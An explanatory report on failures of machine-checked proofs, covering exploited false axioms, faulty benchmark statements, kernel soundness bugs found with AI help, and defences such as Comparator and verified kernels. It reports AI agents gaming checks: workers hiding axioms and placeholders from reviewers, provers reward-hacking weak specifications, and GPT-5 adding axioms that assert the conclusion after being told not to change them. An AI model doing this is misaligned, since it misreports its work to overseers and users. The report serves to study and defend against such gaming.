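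The axiom also distorted comparisons between versions of the solver. A version that could read the names of definitions used the axiom only five times, so it looked much weaker on tlc than the main version, which saw only their logical structure. A third version, which was not trained on definitions, used the axiom 25 times.

The training data may explain the difference. One training package also contained an axiom that asserted False, under another name. A network that ignores names cannot distinguish two definitions with the same structure, so the main version may have learned to use the axiom in the training package and recognized it in the test package. In a different test package, haskell, the faulty axiom has another form, and the main version used it only three times, while the other two versions used it eight and thirteen times. This fits the explanation, although nobody seems to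 have tested it. The third version's 25 uses suggest that plain search can sometimes find such an axiom anyway.

Blaauwbroek and colleagues trained the network to imitate human proofs and never rewarded it for getting a proof accepted. The optimization pressure came from the search, which keeps any proof Coq accepts. An axiom that proves any theorem in a step or two is about the easiest thing for such a search to find.

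### Agents that hid their axioms

The assumptions have become harder to spot now that language-model agents write proofs. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoformBot, a system developed at Meta that translates mathematics textbooks into Lean. An orchestrator splits a book into tasks, worker agents write the definitions and proofs, and reviewer agents approve or reject the work. The system, which mostly used Claude Opus 4.6, worked through 26 textbooks and produced about 500,000 lines of Lean.

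The workers cheated by putting axioms deep in the codebase, hiding placeholders behind helper lemmas, and replacing difficult objects such as manifolds with oversimplified definitions. These definitions spoiled every theorem that used them. Stricter review reduced the cheating, but Rammal and colleagues report that the workers then hid axioms in increasingly subtle ways.

They give no rates for this, so it is hard to say how common the cheating was or how much subtler it became, but the set-up makes the account plausible. Nobody retrained the model during the project, but the system discarded rejected work and tried again. Before each new attempt, a worker had to read a guide with lessons from earlier failures. Several workers could also race on the same task, and the first to pass all the checks won. A system like this selects for work that gets past the reviewer, whether or not any single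 agent is trying to deceive.

Rammal and colleagues responded with several layers of checks. They gave workers and reviewers a list of forbidden patterns, such as replacing a theorem with a trivial statement or building the desired result into a definition. They also wrote a program that maps dependencies between declarations and flags suspicious proofs, including those that merely return one of their assumptions or rely on a contradiction. Both kinds of proof can be legitimate, so language-model judges review the flagged cases.

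By this standard, the system formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71.3%. A theorem can count as a success even if it cites another target whose proof contains a placeholder, and only the cited target then counts as a failure. This scoring is sensible, because otherwise one gap would make every theorem that depends on it count as a failure too. But a success may still depend on an unproved statement, so anyone who wants to rely on a particular theorem needs its full axiom report.

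Mathematicians with Lean expertise reviewed one of the books, Richard Stanley's notes on algebraic combinatorics, where the system's own checks had passed 37 of 39 targets. They found most of it solid, but the last two results depended on added axioms. One axiom stated the eigenvalues of a matrix and the other gave a formula for its trace, and together they replaced the hard part of the argument.

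An axiom report would have listed both, but it would have missed another problem the reviewers found, a lemma whose conditions include an equation it should have proved. Extra conditions are sometimes legitimate. The Lean version of a theorem of Kronecker's adds a condition that the book omits, and the reviewers approved it because the theorem is false without it.

### Assumptions in verified code

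In Dafny and in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, the programmer usually has to add annotations to help the verifier, such as loop invariants (conditions that hold on every pass through a loop). An `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. If that condition is `false`, everything after it verifies, for the same reason that the axiom about 100 proved Goldbach's conjecture.

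*DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark in which models restore missing annotations, gives examples of cheating by assuming `false` or switching verification off. Dafny reports no errors in these programs, but the benchmark counts them as failures. Rules like this are easy to enforce because the forbidden constructs are visible in the program text.

A model can also pass the verifier by changing the program. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), the task is to add invariants to a loop that rearranges an array. The model starts the loop one position earlier so that a simpler invariant is enough, and the verifier then checks a different program from the one in the task. *DafnyPro* guards against this by comparing the model's output with the original code.

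Comparing files doesn't help when the original specification already required almost nothing. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a set of Verus tasks, translated from Dafny, in which many specifications contained conditions that are always true, so almost any program would verify. A language model filtered the tasks by judging each one five times under slightly different prompts, with a majority vote deciding whether to keep it. Only 67 tasks remained. Such a filter can catch problems that no fixed rule describes, but its accuracy depends on the model's judgement.

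Weak specifications can also make training look more successful than it is. In Tan's first Dafny training run, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the model had learned to exploit weak specifications. Tan then removed underspecified and vulnerable tasks and trained again, letting the model revise its programs using the verifier's feedback. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the two runs used different tasks and methods, the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much the model cheated. But the second result is much better evidence that the model learned to write verified programs.

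### When an axiom is acceptable

A ban on added axioms would be simple and suits benchmarks and training, but it would be too strict for research. Mathematicians constantly build on published theorems, and many of these don't yet exist in Lean. Rute can imagine accepting a proof that takes one important earlier result as an axiom because that result is too hard to verify in Lean, but he warns that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Rammal and colleagues allow axioms for statements that a textbook gives without proof, for instance when it refers the reader elsewhere.

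Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has the stricter policy and relies on human reviewers to enforce it. Yury Kudryashov explained that maintainers would decline any contribution that declares an axiom, although they had no automatic check for one at the time (Kudryashov and Rute, 2025). This can work when reviewers read every contribution, but they can hardly do that when agents produce half a million lines.

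An author who assumes an earlier theorem as an axiom should say so next to the main claim, in ordinary mathematical language, and cite the published proof. The author should include the axiom report for the final theorem so that readers can see that nothing else was assumed. Someone also has to compare the axiom with the published theorem, because dropping a single condition can make a true result false, and any statement can be proved from a false axiom.

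Stating the earlier result as an explicit condition of the theorem ("if this result holds, then so does the new one") is often safer than adding it as an axiom. A false condition affects only the theorems that include it, whereas any proof in the project can use a false axiom. The condition also appears in the formal statement, though that helps only if someone reads the statement.

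## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a careful reader can misread a formal statement, because Lean gives some familiar symbols unfamiliar meanings. A kernel with no bugs will still accept a correct proof of a statement that nobody meant to write.

### Two small examples

In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 when the numbers are natural numbers. A Lean function has to return a value for every input, and since no natural number equals −1, subtraction returns 0 whenever the second number is larger. Division by zero and the square root of a negative number also give 0.

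These conventions can turn a true theorem into a false one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, whose audit flagged the 199 added axioms in ProverBench, give the example of a problem that asks for a proof that t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 exactly when t = 2, where t is a whole number from 1 to 6. On paper, t = 2 gives 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In the Lean version t is a natural number, so 4 − 24 becomes 0 and the total is 180, which means no prover can prove the theorem.

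The same convention can make a theorem too easy to prove. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a payment system never lets a balance go below zero, and represents balances as natural numbers. The proof takes one line, because no natural number is below zero. The system may still pay out 3 coins from an account that holds 2 and record the new balance as 0. A compliance rule written in code could fail in the same way.

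Contradictory assumptions also make a theorem too easy to prove. A theorem that begins "if x < 0 and x > 0" is true whatever its conclusion, for the same reason that the false axiom about 100 proved Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous.

An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, contained a subtler case. The problem concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b, with minimal period N, meaning that N is the smallest positive shift that leaves the word unchanged. The Lean version assumed that no shift below N leaves the word unchanged. But a shift of 0 always does, so the assumptions contradict each other, and a prover can finish in a few lines without proving anything about words. The fix is to rule out only shifts strictly between 0 and N.

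That short proof contains no placeholder and no added axiom. Comparator would accept it too, because its trusted copy of the theorem would contain the same mistake.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Some of these benchmarks have competing versions, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems in total. The checking programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a mechanical certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

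Most of the other findings are warnings, in which a program flagged a risky operation, such as a subtraction a − b, because it could not prove it safe (here, that b is at most a). Some of these are false alarms. When the researchers labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 pointed to real problems. Half of the 398 certified findings are the ProverBench axioms.

Neither total gives an error rate, because the same miniF2F problem can appear in up to seven variants. FormalMath is a better guide to the error rate. Its full version has 141 certified findings in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 39. That count includes only faults that a program can prove, which leaves out many mistranslations.

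The researchers classify faults by whether they come from translating from ordinary language, from the evaluation, or from poor maintenance and errors in the source.

| Where the fault enters | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: missing content | A claim about "some prime p dividing 312" loses both conditions on p | p = 1 satisfies it trivially |
| Translation: wrong content | The minimal period in CombiBench | Anything follows |
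| Translation: wrong numbers or definitions | "The smallest n with 1/2 < n/9" uses whole-number division, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 stays 0 until n = 9 | The right answer, 5, becomes unprovable |
| Evaluation | The `apply?` bug | The harness accepts a theorem that Lean never recorded |
| Maintenance and source | The original wording of a ProverBench problem swaps two variables | Even a faithful translation is false |

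Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were unprovable as written. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina prover had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the problems they came from, and the tested provers' pass rates fell on the corrected versions.

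Twenty problems are too few to estimate the effect's size on a whole benchmark. The two effects can also partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

A strong prover sometimes exposes a bad formal statement by proving it too easily. Harmonic's system Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124 from a database of Paul Erdős's problems, because that version was weaker than Erdős had intended, a mistake nobody had noticed until then.

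An early public translation of the Navier–Stokes problem was worse. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether a smooth flow can break down. Lean users examined the translation in January 2026 in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a thread on their forum. It allowed two outcomes, both impossible as written. The first, that smooth solutions exist forever, required an ordinary number to equal infinity. The second, that a solution breaks down, required that there be no way to extend the solution, but anyone could extend it by declaring that the fluid occupied no space. Mirek Olšák posted a complete "solution" in Lean as a joke less than four hours after Tomas Skrivan pointed out the first flaws.

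Rute wrote in the same thread that he was not worried about the famous problems, because Lean users would quickly scrutinize any claimed solution. He worried more about "the little theorems" that get no such attention, and provers train on thousands of those.

### When the agent also writes the statement

In all these cases, someone other than the prover supplied the faulty statement, so the prover could find and exploit the fault but not create it. For instance, some of Tan's Dafny tasks leaked a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model returned the helper's result.

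An agent that writes both the statement and the proof can make its own task easier. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports severe reward hacking by a prover from the Chinese company Meituan that had only some of this freedom. The harness checked that the target theorem stayed the same, but the prover could edit everything around it, including the context that gives the theorem its meaning. The cheating largely stopped after the developers repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80.

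Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. If training rewards every statement that compiles, a trivial statement gets the same reward as a faithful one. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that such training leads to degenerate shortcuts. *FormaRL* (2025) rewards a statement only if it compiles and a language model judges that it matches the original. With a weaker judge, the trained models typically preserved the meaning less well but produced more statements that compiled. The paper acknowledges that a model could learn to exploit the judge.

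Similar problems come up when models write specifications for software. *SpecRL* (2026) gives an empty specification zero reward, because one that verifies could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *AuXSpec* (2026) also gives no reward to a specification that passes a test by declaring the test's input invalid. Rules like these can only cover shortcuts that the designers have foreseen or observed.

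*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), the most direct study of this behaviour, found less of it than one might expect. The researchers tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms, then prove the conclusion true, prove it false, or report that it was uncertain. In some conditions, the researchers told a model to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another. If the translation is faithful, at most one of these attempts can succeed.

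Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. In those conditions, the models mostly gave up rather than force a proof, reporting failure in 40% to 76% of cases. On one of the two problem sets, both attempts succeeded for at most four of 203 problems after the researchers excluded faulty ones. On the other set, the figure reached 11 of 100, partly because some questions were ambiguous.

The next experiment split the work into two stages. The first stage wrote the premises and the conclusion in Lean, and the second had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half of these axioms asserted the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it made errors in the translation into Lean.

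One problem shows the difference. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs an extra rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is already the conclusion. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully and then added the conclusion as an axiom, although it reported its answer as uncertain. Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's axiom but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because DeepSeek-R1's two stages agree. The language model that judged the translations also missed this error.

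These results are reassuring about models that are only prompted, but they are much weaker evidence about models trained with rewards for accepted proofs, because the experiment included no such training.

A theorem's statement has more chances to change in a long project. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen, based on a team of agents that built a Lean library of statistics. An agent that cannot prove a step may add it to the theorem as an assumption, which the paper calls hypothesis laundering, or put it inside a definition, which it calls definition drift. In both cases the file compiles without a placeholder, but the theorem is weaker.

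### The Navier–Stokes text and its Lean version

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents found the proof after about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it in Lean in another 17. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

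The formal theorem is proved, but it is disputed whether the Lean proof also validates the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that it doesn't. A model translating a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. If the written proof contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from that proof.

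They demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the written proof was still wrong.

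OpenAI's work documents two mismatches. The first concerns Lemma 8.6, which bounds the derivatives of one function using the derivatives of another. To control m derivatives of the result, the text uses m + 4 derivatives of the source, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so Lean has checked a weaker lemma.

The Lean version needs an extra derivative because it uses a different method to sum infinitely many terms, one for each point of a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink as the inverse third power of the distance from the centre in the text, and as the inverse fourth power in the Lean version. Such a sum is finite for any power above two, so this step of the text looks sound. The source function also has derivatives of every order, and Lean accepted the main theorem despite the extra requirement.

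The second mismatch is in inequality (10.19), which bounds a pressure term in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The text's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space, and its proof is different. The text's inequality does not follow directly from the Lean version.

Bastounis and colleagues show convincingly that Lean has not checked these two steps as written. They make no claim about whether OpenAI's text is correct.

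This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but a reader who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with only four extra derivatives has to check the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues call it "mistranslation", which seems a little harsh, because OpenAI's repository says that it formalizes the paper's results, without promising to follow every step. Some departures are also useful. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their agents sometimes choose a different construction to simplify later steps, for example A + B + 1 where the original proof takes the larger of A and B. The researchers recommend allowing this.

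Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A textbook might define n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution, without checking that such a number exists. If none exists, the definition is meaningless and a faithful translator should refuse it. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation compiles anyway. For some families of equations, no program can always tell whether the number exists, even with a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem).

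This impossibility result supports their practical concern less than the examples do. It rules out a translator that handles every conceivable text, and most mathematics contains no definitions of this sort. Meta's textbook project gives stronger support. Although reviewers had found most of Stanley's notes solid, Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined another of the books. The project relied mostly on AI reviewers and counted 56% of that book's target statements as formalized, but McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error.

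Some mathematicians want more than a verified theorem. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

### Fixing the statement first

The best way to guard against wrong statements is for people to settle the formal statement and its definitions before the proof begins. How much they must read then depends little on the length of the proof. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Anthropic's Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines. The theorem's statement fits on one line and mentions only whole numbers and their powers. A person can review that line and let the kernel check the rest. For Navier–Stokes, the reviewer must also check how the statement defines a smooth flow, its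 energy and its breakdown.

*GenLimitLib* (2026), a Lean library for a branch of learning theory, follows this order. Each test theorem had a complete written proof, a matching Lean statement and a private Lean proof before any model attempted it. The models then had to prove exactly that Lean statement. The private proof rules out unprovable targets, such as the one about t² − 12t + 180, but it would not necessarily reveal a vacuous one. To check for vacuity, a reviewer can try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, as the audit's programs do.

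AI reviewers are cheaper than human reviewers but less reliable. Chen and colleagues also freeze the main statement before the proof begins, after an agent compares it with the original text. On 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all of their system's statements compiled, but only about 57% to 62% were faithful to the original text. In the benchmark audit, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning caught 91% of the labelled faults, but only 24% of its flags were correct. A model with that record can help a human reviewer decide where to look.

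Wei and colleagues make human review easier. One of their agents lists each assumption of a main theorem beside the textbook passage that justifies it and flags any assumption without a source, so a person can check the list line by line.

Software also has to enforce the freeze. In the second stage, Kim and colleagues instructed GPT-5 not to modify the axioms, but it added new ones. A tool such as Comparator, which compares the finished file with the approved statement and definitions, would reject those additions.

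With these precautions, a verified proof is excellent evidence that the intended theorem is true, but it does not validate a separate written proof. Bastounis and colleagues already assume a faithful formal statement in their main argument, so their objection still holds.

### Verified software and its surroundings

For software, someone must also decide which parts of a program need a theorem. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved properties of it in Lean. One main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. That theorem alone would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged. The project's other proofs cover parts of the compression format.

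kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the result. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the code would not look verified, and set a Claude agent to work on it. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs in the hope that it fails. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code.

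It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files didn't check the content size stated in a file, so a malicious file could crash the program. The developers had proved no theorems about that part. The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The runtime could write past the end of its allocated memory. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that point.

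Neither bug contradicts the theorem about compression. The agents could have prevented the crash by proving that the archive reader checks sizes before using them. No theorem about lean-zip would have fixed the runtime bug, because the proofs rely on the runtime working correctly.

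## Errors in the proof kernel, and AI that searches for them

In every Lean failure described so far, the kernel worked correctly. It never received DeepSeek's faulty proofs, and it correctly accepted proofs that relied on a false axiom, because anything follows from a false axiom. In 2026, people using AI found a series of errors in the kernels of both Rocq and Lean. One of the Lean errors led to a "disproof" of a famous conjecture, and two separate checkers accepted that "disproof".

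### Why one error is enough

A kernel has a soundness error if it accepts a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms. People usually demonstrate such an error by proving False. Since anything follows from False, a few more lines can then prove Goldbach's conjecture, its negation, or that a payment system never loses money. Even a tiny error, such as a missing check on a kind of definition that mathematicians rarely use, is as damaging as a wrong rule for addition, because whoever writes the proof can choose to use that kind of definition.

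A false axiom has the same effect, but it appears in the axiom report. A kernel error need not leave any trace there.

In principle the error could be in Lean's logic or in the program that implements it. The Lean errors of 2026 were programming mistakes, and mathematicians have good reasons to trust the logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses. The paper also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with added assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore mean a contradiction in the strengthened set theory too.

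Lean's kernel can contain such mistakes because it does more than check individual logical steps. It also checks definitions of inductive types, which list the ways to build a type's members. For instance, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number, and from that definition the kernel generates the rule of induction. A tree can be defined as a node that holds a list of smaller trees, so "tree" appears in its own definition, inside another type. Lean calls such a type nested, and the kernel has to work out whether the definition is safe. The kernel also decides by calculation whether two expressions are equal, and it stores earlier answers to save time. The checks on inductive types and on equality both went wrong in the summer of 2026.

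### From Rocq in March to Lean in August

In March 2026, people working with Claude Opus 4.6 and with help from experts found seven errors in Rocq's kernel.

In July, Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's kernel did not check one kind of definition for stray variables. The fix came out on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the error. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean compiles a file, and such a malicious one already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The error did not affect Comparator, the strict checking tool.

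The next error got far more attention. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no placeholders. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

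Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and is chief architect of the nonprofit that develops it. He explains that the kernel did not check part of a nested type's definition. Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the error, because the front end checks that part and rejects a bad definition, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel. (In the 2025 DeepSeek case, the front end failed instead.) *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the error could be exploited even through Comparator.

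nanoda did not have this error. The old version had an unrelated one, a missing check on a name, and Kumar's file used both errors at once. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda error, and a fix had gone in about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works with de Moura, suggested that models strong enough to find such errors had simply become available. The public evidence doesn't settle this. If the model did use the report, then publishing a fix for one checker gives attackers something to work with until everyone has updated.

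De Moura's team then looked for more errors. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The AI found several other programming mistakes, and nanoda caught them all. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve kernel changes from this period, including the two July fixes. Five of the twelve fix definite soundness errors, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of the five errors affected people who used Comparator with the official kernel alone. Most of the other six changes are hardening, meaning extra checks against errors that nobody has yet found.

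Later in August, Selsam reported three more ways to prove False, this time found with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describes the fixes. An OpenAI agent produced two exploits from one of the three errors.

The table covers the main Lean errors of the summer. It leaves out some that could not get past Comparator.

| Release with the fix | Class of error | What would have stopped a false proof |
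|---|---|---|
| 22 July | No check for stray variables in one kind of definition | Comparator |
| 28 July | Part of a nested type's definition left unchecked | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | Failure to recognize that some types may be propositions | nanoda |
| 21 August | Answers about equality depended on earlier questions | nanoda, or a new tool of Breitner's |
| 21 August | Some malformed terms wrongly classed as non-propositions | Probably lean4lean, another kernel; nanoda accepted the false proof |
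| 21 August | Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | Any kernel not built on Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |

The last error was in Lean's runtime, not the kernel's own code, and required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The August release also dealt with faults in older versions of GMP, an outside library that Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers. In rare cases, these could make Lean produce wrong results. The kernel is small, but it runs on top of much larger programs.

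In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a short "proof" of the theorem that relied on `native_decide`, which left an extra axiom in the axiom report. The fault behind the "proof" was not a kernel error.

People directed these searches to find errors, and at least in Selsam's case they were working with Lean's developers to fix them. A deliberate bug hunt is not gaming under the definition used here. AI found several kernel errors in one summer, in software that experts had studied for years. The searches do not show that a prover in training has ever used such an error, and nobody has published a case of one doing so.

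A prover may be slow to find a kernel error during training. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, the three later August errors all required deliberately constructed input and would not be triggered by ordinary source code. By contrast, DeepSeek's small model needed only two fairly ordinary ingredients to make the warning disappear. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, and a proof that depends on several strange parts earns no reward until all of them are present. This obstacle weakens as models learn more about Lean's internals, because a model that can find a kernel error when asked presumably also knows enough to try it unasked.

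### What Comparator stops

Lean's developers wrote Comparator to check proofs whose authors may be trying to cheat. It was first used in the AIMO competitions, where AI systems compete on olympiad mathematics, and Lean now also uses it to judge submissions to a public leaderboard for AI formalization. Those submissions must pass Comparator but need not be readable. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it also means that the leaderboard rewards any submission that passes.

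Comparator's main defence is to separate the submission's code from the checking. According to Lean's *Comparator*, a separate program exports the compiled definitions and proofs from the sandbox as inert data, and Comparator runs its checks on that data. It never loads Lean's compiled files, although doing so would be faster, because Lean places their contents directly in memory, where a doctored file could do damage.

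Rechecking the export in a clean process was enough for Hulin's error, which needed hostile code running next to the kernel. It cannot help when the kernel wrongly accepts a bad definition, because the export preserves that definition and the kernel accepts it again.

After the Collatz file, some people suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write such a definition. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could bypass the front end by writing the compiled file directly or changing the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to be able to reject a bad definition on its own. He seems right about the kernel, but a laboratory that trains a prover might still want to forbid metaprograms in submissions, if its problems don't need them, to leave the prover fewer things to try.

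Even with a correct kernel, Comparator can accept a solution that doesn't answer the question if the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose the challenge is to define an answer, true or false, and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A solver can define the answer as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step, and all of Comparator's checks will pass. Its documentation therefore tells users to have a person or another program review every solution to this kind of challenge.

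Users also have to trust the sandbox. The documented way to start Comparator is through an extra command that guards against a known weakness in the current sandbox program. A later version of Linux is due to fix that weakness.

### Two checkers and one adversary

The obvious way to guard against errors in one kernel is to run a second. An earlier version of the Lean Language Reference noted that Comparator used only the official kernel. Comparator then added nanoda as an option that users had to switch on, and its online version has run nanoda by default since the Collatz case. For proofs that may be malicious, the current manual recommends a "paranoid" mode, which runs several kernels and accepts a proof only if all of them do.

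An example with invented numbers shows how much a second checker can help. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 faulty proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both accept 1 faulty proof in a million. If they share some mistakes, so that the second accepts a tenth of the faulty proofs that get past the first, both accept 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many.

Even a failure rate of one in a million can matter in training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used 8,192 verdicts per iteration. If every verdict were on a faulty proof of a random kind, the checker would accept one about every 122 iterations, and that proof would earn a reward.

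The bigger problem is that rates describe faults that arrive at random, but an adversary chooses which proofs to submit. If even one invalid proof passes both checkers, an adversary who finds it can submit it every time. The second checker still makes the search harder, because the adversary needs a single file that exploits a flaw in each program, as Kumar's file did.

The other errors of that summer give mixed evidence on the value of independent checkers. nanoda caught everything in Selsam's first batch and both exploits of the equality error. But it accepted a false proof that relied on misclassified propositions, although Bailey had written it separately and in a different language. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents lean4lean as the first complete alternative to the official kernel for the current version of Lean. It checks all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official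 kernel. But it had the same gap as that kernel in the Collatz case, because Mario Carneiro had modelled its treatment of inductive types on the official code, and a port is unlikely to catch mistakes in the design it copies.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* reports that a recent version of nanoda rejected all 97 faulty proofs in a public test collection and accepted 148 of 150 good ones. The collection includes tests for the known exploits, so the perfect score on faulty proofs mainly confirms that nanoda no longer has those errors, and doesn't show how many others remain. People who rely on two kernels also need current versions of both. De Moura makes this point, noting that the version of nanoda from a week later would have rejected the Collatz file.

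### Kernels with a correctness proof

A more ambitious defence is to prove that a kernel has no soundness errors. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean came with four kernels besides the official one, two of them verified.

The first of the verified kernels, con-leche, is written in Lean. Claude models wrote the program and its consistency proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that set theory contains objects that behave as the accepted definitions and theorems require. No object can make False true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False unless set theory is inconsistent. This eliminates programming mistakes in the kernel's code, including every mistake of the Collatz kind.

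Con-leche's extra safety does not make it slower than the official kernel. On Mathlib, it executes about 0.69 times as many instructions, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. That weakens the usual objection that a full recheck is too slow for a training harness, though compiling and exporting each proof still takes time.

The consistency proof does depend on the official kernel, which checked it, and an error in that kernel could in principle have made it accept an invalid proof. But the Arena's tests include con-leche's Lean code, presumably with the consistency proof, and nanoda accepts that code. A flaw in the official kernel alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result.

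Verification also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche relies on. The August memory error was in that layer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's checking method. The two programs run on different compilers and runtimes. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both contain the same fault, and he expects a third verified kernel, lean4lean, within months.

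De Moura now also considers the size of Lean projects a major concern. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and he concedes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects this large. So the largest AI-written proofs are the hardest to cross-check, and they are also the hardest for people to read.

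### Whether a false proof will survive scrutiny

De Moura expects AI agents to keep finding vulnerabilities in the kernel, but he is fairly confident in proof checking provided that people build more kernels, verify them and run them all. He thinks the Collatz case supports checking with independent kernels, since getting past two of them took two distinct errors. That is a fair reading of one case, but the misclassified propositions from August fit it less well, because one false proof got past the then-current versions of both the official kernel and nanoda.

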